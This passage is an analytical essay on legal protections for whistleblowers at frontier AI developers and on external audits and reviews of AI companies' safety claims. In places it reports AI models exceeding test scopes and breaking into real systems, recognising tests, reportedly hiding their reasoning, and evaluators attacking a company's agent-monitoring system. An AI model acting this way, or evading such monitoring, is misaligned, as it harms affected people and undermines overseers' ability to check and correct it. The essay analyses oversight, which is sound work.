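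Sayidali and colleagues give the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face as an example. An OpenAI employee who had foreseen it and warned a government body might not have had legal protection, because it was not clear that running the test was unlawful. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public only when they come from government employees. In the private sector, Congress has mostly protected reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. For example, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed after the energy company Enron collapsed, protects employees of listed companies who report fraud on shareholders.

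California's general law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, is broader in one respect. As LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains, it covers employees in every industry and suspected violations of almost any kind. But there must be a suspected violation. New York's general law also covers a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, whether or not anyone has broken the law. (Illinois extended its own general law in a similar way in 2025.)

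### The rules in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, was the first American state law with protections specifically for staff of frontier AI developers. The table compares it with the other main rules and with a federal bill that Congress has not passed.

| Rule | Who has protection | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
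| California's general law | Employees in any industry | Suspected violations of the law | A government or law enforcement agency, or a superior | A lawsuit against the employer |
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Act | California's attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate | A lawsuit, legal fees, and a court order against the retaliation |
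| New York's general law | Current and former employees, and some contractors | Suspected violations, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | A supervisor or a public body | A lawsuit for reinstatement and lost pay |
| EU whistleblower directive, as applied to the AI Act | Current and former workers, contractors and job applicants | Breaches of the AI Act | The company or the authorities, and the public in some circumstances | Claims in national courts, where the employer must justify its treatment of the worker |
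| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act (a bill) | Current and former employees | AI-related violations, security weaknesses, and substantial and specific dangers | Congress, federal authorities or a superior | Reinstatement and double back pay |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Sayidali and colleagues compare this definition unfavourably with the older standard of substantial and specific danger. They have a point, but employees can also report that the company has broken the Act itself, even if there is no prospect of mass death.

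The definition of a covered employee may exclude more people. Late amendments narrowed it, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*. A researcher who tests models for dangerous abilities should qualify, but an outside contractor who runs the same tests does not. Jacob Coxon, who trained models at Anthropic, probably would not have qualified, although someone who trains a model may be the first to notice it behaving oddly.

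For the employees it covers, the law is stronger than the one that failed Richard Parks at Three Mile Island. An employee must show that the report contributed to the dismissal or other punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same anyway. A court can order the company to stop retaliating while the case continues, and an appeal does not suspend that order. Parks ran out of money before Bechtel's appeal ended. The law also bars contracts that prevent a covered employee from making a protected report, so a confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop that employee from reporting a failed test to the attorney general if the report meets the law's conditions.

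Large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. According to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), the company gives the person who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and sends its officers and directors a quarterly summary of reports and responses. In *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, Luskin (2025) counted the secure channel and the duty to tell staff their rights among the law's strengths.

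The quarterly summaries may be valuable evidence. Directors who have received one cannot easily claim later that nobody told them. A lawyer or investigator who knows that the law requires the summaries can also request them by quarter, without an informant to reveal that they exist. A company could keep the summaries from being useful evidence by writing them vaguely.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Staff in New York can still use the state's general whistleblower law.

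Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* reports that Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, with approval from OpenAI and Anthropic. The law requires large developers to run an anonymous reporting channel with monthly updates and quarterly summaries. California already required the same things, although Davis Wright Tremaine presents the Illinois requirements as going further. Illinois does let covered employees use the attorney general's Workplace Rights Hotline. The Act creates no private right of action, according to the official synopsis in LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so an employee who suffers retaliation may have to rely on the state or sue under Illinois's general law.

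### Europe and the federal bill

The European Union's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. Workers can report to their company or directly to the authorities, and the AI Office, which supervises the most capable models, opened an anonymous online channel for such reports in November 2025. Unlike the American state laws, the directive also lets workers go to the public if the company or the authorities have failed to act in time, or if there is good reason to fear an imminent danger to the public. This is close to the signatories' fourth request, but it protects only reports of breaches of EU law. The directive also mainly helps people whose work falls under European law, while most frontier models come from companies in California.

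The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would cover dangers that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the bill in May of that year. His office's *Grassley Introduces AI Whistleblower Protection Act* blamed restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements for a "chilling effect" on people who wanted to tell the government, including Congress, what they knew. The bill was still in the Senate's labour committee in June 2026, according to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, although 22 groups had written to the committee's chairman to support it.

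That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The amendment also covers contractors. A separate bipartisan draft, the Great American AI Act, also has whistleblower provisions. Sayidali and colleagues approve of two features of these proposals. Employees need only a reasonable belief in the danger, and employers can't use clauses agreed in advance to force disputes into arbitration and out of the public courts.

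### An evaluator and a missing test

Suppose an employee of a large AI developer in San Francisco tests whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon. In one of three tests, the model's score crosses the danger threshold in the company's safety framework. The system card reports only the other two tests. Her manager tells her that the third test was faulty, but she does not believe it.

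She can almost certainly tell California's attorney general. She is a covered employee because her job is to assess catastrophic risks. She need not show that the model is likely to kill anyone, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments, including the results, and forbids materially false or misleading statements about such risks. The company may redact some material, for instance to protect trade secrets or public safety, but it should explain the redaction as far as it safely can and must keep the full version for five years. If the manager turns out to be right about the faulty test, she is still protected as long as she had reasonable cause for her belief.

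Her position would change if the missing test had measured how the model talks to suicidal teenagers. SB 53 would probably not apply, because the risk does not meet the law's definition of catastrophic. She might still rely on California's general law if she reasonably believed that the card deceived consumers. Florida accuses OpenAI of much the same thing.

Neither California law protects an employee who talks to a journalist. The company could dismiss her and perhaps sue her for breach of confidence, even if everything she said was true. An employee in Paris would have a better chance under the EU directive, but she would need to identify a breach of EU law and would usually have to report it to the authorities first. Leaving a test out of a public system card might not be a breach, because the company can still describe the test in the documents it gives the AI Office.

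**A litigant.** She has no special protection if she hands the result to a lawyer who is suing the company. If that lawyer calls her as a witness, a confidentiality agreement generally cannot stop her from answering questions the court requires her to answer. Reporting the result to California's attorney general would be a safer way to get it into a lawsuit, because that office enforces SB 53 and has also been suing OpenAI since November 2026. The report would probably not reach the public at first.

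SB 53 does not protect people who work for independent testing organisations, because they are not the developer's employees. Like those employees, they sign confidentiality agreements, and they depend on the developer's goodwill for access to its next model.

### Dismissals at OpenAI

Two disputed cases at OpenAI show how hard it would be to apply these rules. In the first, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in early 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a planned release of erotic content on ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety. The company said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. The timing is suspicious but proves little, since she could have both objected to the product and mistreated a colleague.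 SB 53 would probably not help her, because erotica is not a catastrophic risk. Her protection would therefore depend on whether she had reported something she reasonably believed to be illegal.

In the second case, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, whom it accused of mishandling sensitive information. The company denied that safety concerns or speaking out had anything to do with their dismissal. The three disputed its account in a letter that they sent to OpenAI's oversight groups and posted on social media, according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). They wrote that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs.

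Their accounts differ. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak said the company objected to how he had communicated with METR, the non-profit evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni, who was working with other companies on keeping AI reasoning open to monitoring, said he was told that OpenAI no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Wang said an IT error had given her access to an executive's email, and that she opened it by accident and reported it within minutes.

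In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026) conclude that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for allegedly doing so. The three writers help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. Their summary fits the cases of Korbak and Balesni, if those two are right about why they were dismissed, but not Wang's own account. OpenAI has not given enough detail for outsiders to decide between the two versions.

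Even if the researchers' version is correct, SB 53 has a gap. The law lists who can receive protected reports of danger, and METR is not included because it is neither a government body nor part of OpenAI. The Right to Warn signatories had asked for protected access to independent expert bodies like METR. Evaluators also have to rely on staff to explain which records matter, and the next employee assigned to that job may now say less.

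SB 53 requires California's attorney general to publish an annual report, starting in 2027, with anonymised totals of the employee reports the office has reviewed. These totals should indicate how often staff use the legal channels. A low number would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that staff have few concerns, that companies resolve them internally, or that staff do not trust the channels.

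### The case against wider protection

Employers' most obvious objection concerns trade secrets. AI companies compete for the same few thousand people, and a researcher who leaves with a training method can greatly help a rival. Apple alleges that at least 11 more of its former employees kept or used its proprietary information when they went to OpenAI, and Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets* quotes it as calling this "misappropriation at the organizational level". If the law protected anyone who claimed to disclose secrets for safety reasons, some people would use safety as an excuse. But this is mainly an argument against protecting disclosure to the public or to competitors, since an attorney general does not build AI models and can keep a document confidential while investigating it.

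Critics can also object that "substantial and specific danger" is too broad a standard for an industry whose own staff think the technology might kill everyone. If Evan Hubinger is right that the chance of extinction within a decade exceeds 10 per cent, almost any work on the next model could count as a danger. The word "specific" should limit this, and courts have interpreted the phrase for decades in cases about government employees. The standard would probably exclude a forecast like Coxon's but might cover a report that a company had left a named model unmonitored during a hacking exercise. A law drafted this way would mostly protect disclosures that outsiders can check.

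Some employees would certainly misuse it. Someone who expects to lose a job for poor work might file a safety report first, and the company would then have to prove that the report made no difference to the dismissal. That burden would be heaviest for smaller developers without large legal departments. California's business groups were wary of SB 53 more generally. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee listed the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress among the bill's opponents, and Anthropic among its supporters. OpenAI and Anthropic approved Illinois's law, which has similar internal channels. This suggests that the largest developers can accept such rules, though they might resist a right to go to the press.

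The most serious objection is that companies may respond by telling their staff less. ABC News reports that OpenAI defended the October dismissals by saying that its work depended on "a high degree of trust". A company that fears disclosure can restrict test results to a handful of people. General Electric warned of a similar response when it said its next task force might report orally. Safety researchers would then find fewer problems, and fewer colleagues would be able to confirm their findings. Protecting only reports to regulators reduces this risk, since a company with nothing to hide from the attorney general loses little when an employee reports to that office.

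## Published AI safety claims and the people allowed to check them

The evaluator in the San Francisco example has a strong case because her company published a system card that she can show is incomplete. If the company had published nothing, she could report one bad test but not show that anyone had misled the public. Robert Pollard's best evidence similarly contradicted the NRC's public finding on Indian Point 3's isolation valves. David Robinson's essay on OpenAI's culture did not challenge any particular published statement, so outsiders had little to check.

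### What developers commit themselves to

AI companies now publish many claims that an insider could contradict. Besides system cards and safety frameworks, some publish documents that resemble a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

| Document | A typical claim | A fact that would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| System card | The model stayed below the danger threshold in testing | The company ran another test, in which the model crossed it |
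| Safety framework | The company will add certain safeguards before it releases a high-risk model | The company released such a model without them |
| Safety case | The model is safe enough, for the reasons given | One of the reasons is false |

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) comes close to a full safety case. It covers unreleased models as well as public ones. It addresses one danger, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend), in eight numbered claims. The third is that severe, so far unnoticed misalignment across all of a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, one of which relies on Anthropic's tests of its models' behaviour.

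A simplified argument of this kind, with invented numbers, might run as follows:

- Claim: the model is unlikely to have a hidden tendency to sabotage its developer's work.
- Evidence: in 1,000 tests that gave it an opportunity for sabotage, it never took one.
- Assumption: the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use.

If the assumption holds, 1,000 clean tests give 95 per cent confidence that the model would commit sabotage in fewer than about 3 of every 1,000 similar situations. An outsider can check that arithmetic and ask whether the tests were realistic. But suppose an employee has seen internal records showing that the model recognised 900 of the 1,000 situations as tests. Its good behaviour in those 900 is weak evidence of what it does when it thinks nobody is testing it. The other 100 tests show, with the same confidence, only that the sabotage rate is below about 3 in 100.

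The employee has discredited the assumption, so the published evidence no longer supports the claim, but she has not shown that the model is dangerous. Norman Lauben did much the same to the AEC's cooling calculations when he questioned a single input. An employee could also discredit the evidence if she knew that the company had left out some tests in which the model committed sabotage. To refute the claim directly, she would need to have seen a persistent tendency to sabotage, and such knowledge is much rarer.

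Anthropic lists among the limitations of its argument that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. That is to its credit, and staff and reviewers can also learn from it which records matter most. Some of its other claims would be harder to contradict. No single fact could refute its view that catastrophic harm from unnoticed, pervasive misalignment is "somewhat likely to be mitigated". The vague wording may honestly reflect how little anyone knows, but a company that wanted to avoid contradiction would write the same way.

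### Disputes over OpenAI's framework

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity risk under its framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, compared the framework with the model's safety report. It concluded that the rating should have triggered safeguards against a model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place. The group alleged a breach of California's SB 53, which forbids misleading statements about compliance.

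OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it admitted the wording was "ambiguous". According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had tried to clarify the rule in the safety report, where it wrote that the extra safeguards were needed only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" the ability to act autonomously over long periods. This has some logic, because a model that cannot work alone for long has fewer chances to sabotage anything. But OpenAI published the clarification alongside the model that benefited from it.

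Both documents were public, so outsiders could find this discrepancy, but an insider could help to resolve it. If a 2025 memo shows that OpenAI treated the cybersecurity rating alone as enough to require the safeguards, the company changed its reading when the rule became inconvenient. Its defence is much stronger if earlier memos also mentioned autonomy.

The attack on Hugging Face in July led to a second dispute. OpenAI's framework has a higher rating, "Critical", which requires specified safeguards before development of such a model can continue. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, told Fortune (2026) that the internal model "looks awfully like" it met the Critical definition for cybersecurity, and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson of the Midas Project thought a plain reading of the framework put the models at that level. The critics again relied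 on public sources, namely the framework and the companies' disclosures about the attack. OpenAI said in November that it had adopted new safety requirements, but this does not settle which rating the July model deserved.

In Model Republic's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, the Midas Project argues that commitments "seem to give way" when they conflict with a release. The Midas Project is a campaigning group that looks for violations, so its list probably includes the cases that look worst. It can also find only departures that are visible in public information. The public learned from staff about the alleged shortfall in computing power for OpenAI's control team and the rushed testing of GPT-4o, and comparing published documents would not have revealed either.

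### A miscounted answer

A company can also let outsiders read its private evidence. The main organisation that does this work is METR, the evaluator that OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face attack. Donations fund METR, and it takes no payment from AI companies, though they give it free use of their models. It first reviewed an Anthropic risk report in October 2025. According to METR, it read unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. This led to several revisions of both the report and the review. The changes probably improved the report, but a reader who sees only the final version cannot tell which errors the reviewers caught.

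METR avoided this problem in a May 2026 review by publishing its opinion of the original report alongside an updated one. In February 2026 Anthropic had argued, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used Claude Opus 4.6, that there was very little risk that this model or any weaker Anthropic model would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. Anthropic gave METR private material for the May review, and METR also used material it had obtained for an earlier one. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the older evidence, which included a draft of an internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages missing from the public version of the earlier report.

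METR (2026) judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had found that people answer such surveys unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR added that the argument left out the intermediate possibility that AI greatly speeds up AI research without fully automating it.

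METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, because its own tests of Opus 4.6 pointed that way and there were no public reports of the model automating a whole field. An employee who had noticed the miscounted answer might have concluded that the company was hiding a danger. METR could say that the argument was poor but the conclusion was probably right, which is a valuable finding that dissidents seldom provide.

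### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's most thorough review, of Anthropic, ran from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) says it took the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff and about fifteen interviews. The reviewers studied internal data on test scores (including those of unreleased models), computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic could decline individual requests. By comparison, the NRC's first reading of the Reed Report took two officials two days.

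Most of the reviewers judged that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. They guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration.

METR also compared Anthropic's public claims with its private ones, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) presents both. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two, and it thought the true figure was more likely lower than higher. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been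 more informative than "less than two".

The public sentence was defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left out how close the estimate was and how unsure the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Readers learned this on 5 November, sixteen weeks later. Such a threshold is meant to give people time to react, so the delay matters even if the models were safe.

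Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, answered that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

METR published its main conclusions freely but not the reasons for them. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR acknowledges in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that it "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions had occurred and whether its findings depended on them, and it used this right to publish a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Anthropic said it was removing information that could help other developers go faster. McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder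 to check.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because describing what speeds up AI research would help the very companies that Anthropic says should slow down. But readers must still take METR's word for most of the case. They are better placed than the public was with the Reed Report, because METR is not a regulator defending its own record and it told them where the gaps were. The Black Fox intervenors were better placed still, because their lawyers could question General Electric's witness using the original wording.

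Other reviews had tighter terms. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) had only the internal report to work from in their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. In the review of several developers for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, any company could withdraw partway through. Companies could also remove details, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. However, the companies had no right to approve the draft, which METR showed them a week before publication.

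### Tests from outside

Outsiders can make some discoveries without a dissident or access to a company's files. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 by asking it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers had deliberately left the internet connected. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations. The institute published this on 4 August 2026, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined the records further.

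Another laboratory with the same model and set-up could try to reproduce the figure of nine in 43, or about 21 per cent, but nobody can reproduce an unnamed employee's statement that a model is hard to control. American officials may produce similar test results, since the government signed agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026).

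Outsiders can also test a company's safeguards. In October 2026 METR published the results of a three-week test in which one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety research group, attacked the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities. A METR employee had done the same at Anthropic in March. These tests matter because the safety cases rely on monitoring to catch a misaligned model before it does much harm.

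Even the prospect of a review can expose errors. In July 2026 Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and disclosed three incidents in which its models had broken into real systems. While gathering records for METR in August, it found a set that the search had missed, which included a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as bad, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The company presumably did not know about the January incident before August, so an insider might have been unable to reveal it.

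### The audits now arriving

So far these reviews have depended on invitations. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have now agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, under the accord they signed with the White House in September. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the other deadlines. By the same date, each company must form an internal safety team and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it must set minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

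The pledges are voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The companies may also hire auditors a month before there are standards to audit. Anthropic has gone further than the accord requires. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team would have access like that of Anthropic employees, and argued that evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess.

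From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to obtain a yearly audit of their compliance by an independent third party. Latham & Watkins notes that only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The maximum fine for a first violation is less than 0.2 per cent of such a company's annual revenue, so the embarrassment of a bad audit may matter more than the fine. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that the delay until 2028 gives people time to build the necessary expertise.

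A compliance audit normally checks whether a company followed the rules, many of which the company wrote itself. An auditor could have settled whether OpenAI's February interpretation of its framework predated GPT-5.3-Codex, but might have had no authority to say that the framework was too weak. The Midas Project similarly complains that developers write the standards others use to grade them.

### Whether auditors can replace insiders

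There are good reasons to rely on auditors. They get documents lawfully, so nobody has to resign or risk a lawsuit. They can question contented employees as well as alarmed ones, which reduces the problem that people who leave may be unrepresentative. They can also correct what insiders believe. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them, on average, about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated from wider data that the models were improving only about twice as fast. The two figures measure different things, but a reporter who had heard only the first would have badly exaggerated the company's progress to the public.

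Repeatable tests also do not require trust in the auditor. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

But an auditor has some of the difficulties that intervenors had. An auditor with access to millions of records still needs to know which to ask for, and an employee can help by saying that a test exists. A company that can decline requests may decline the one that matters. The auditor also needs the company's cooperation for the next review and may soften a finding to keep it, perhaps without noticing. A former employee has less reason to soften one.

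Auditors compete with insiders but also depend on them. METR's interviews at Anthropic were useful only to the extent that people answered frankly, and the October dismissals may discourage frankness at OpenAI. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that the Illinois law combines audits with confidential reporting channels for staff. This combination is sensible, but it would work better if employees could also report to the auditor in confidence. Auditors would then learn where to look and could check accusations against the records before anyone published them.

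Unreleased models are the hardest thing for outsiders to test, and even reviewers who get access before launch have little time. METR (2026) had ten business days to evaluate Claude Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on what Anthropic supplied: scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could edit the summary of the evaluation, although METR approved the final text. When METR (2026) published a similar summary for Mythos 5.2 in November, it referred readers to its eleven-week assessment for a broader picture.

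In the eleven-week assessment, by contrast, METR saw the scores of unreleased models but neither asked for nor received access to the models. It could therefore use Anthropic's measurements to judge how capable the models were, but could not independently check what Axios's sources had claimed about models hiding their reasoning. A company may also use a model internally for months before launching it, or never launch it, so a test timed for the launch can come after much of the danger has passed.

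No test of a model can reveal the decisions its developer made. Suppose a researcher objects to an experiment in a meeting, a manager overrules the objection, and nobody writes it down. An auditor will later find a harmless result and complete paperwork, and only the people in the room can tell the auditor that the company ran the experiment against a researcher's advice.
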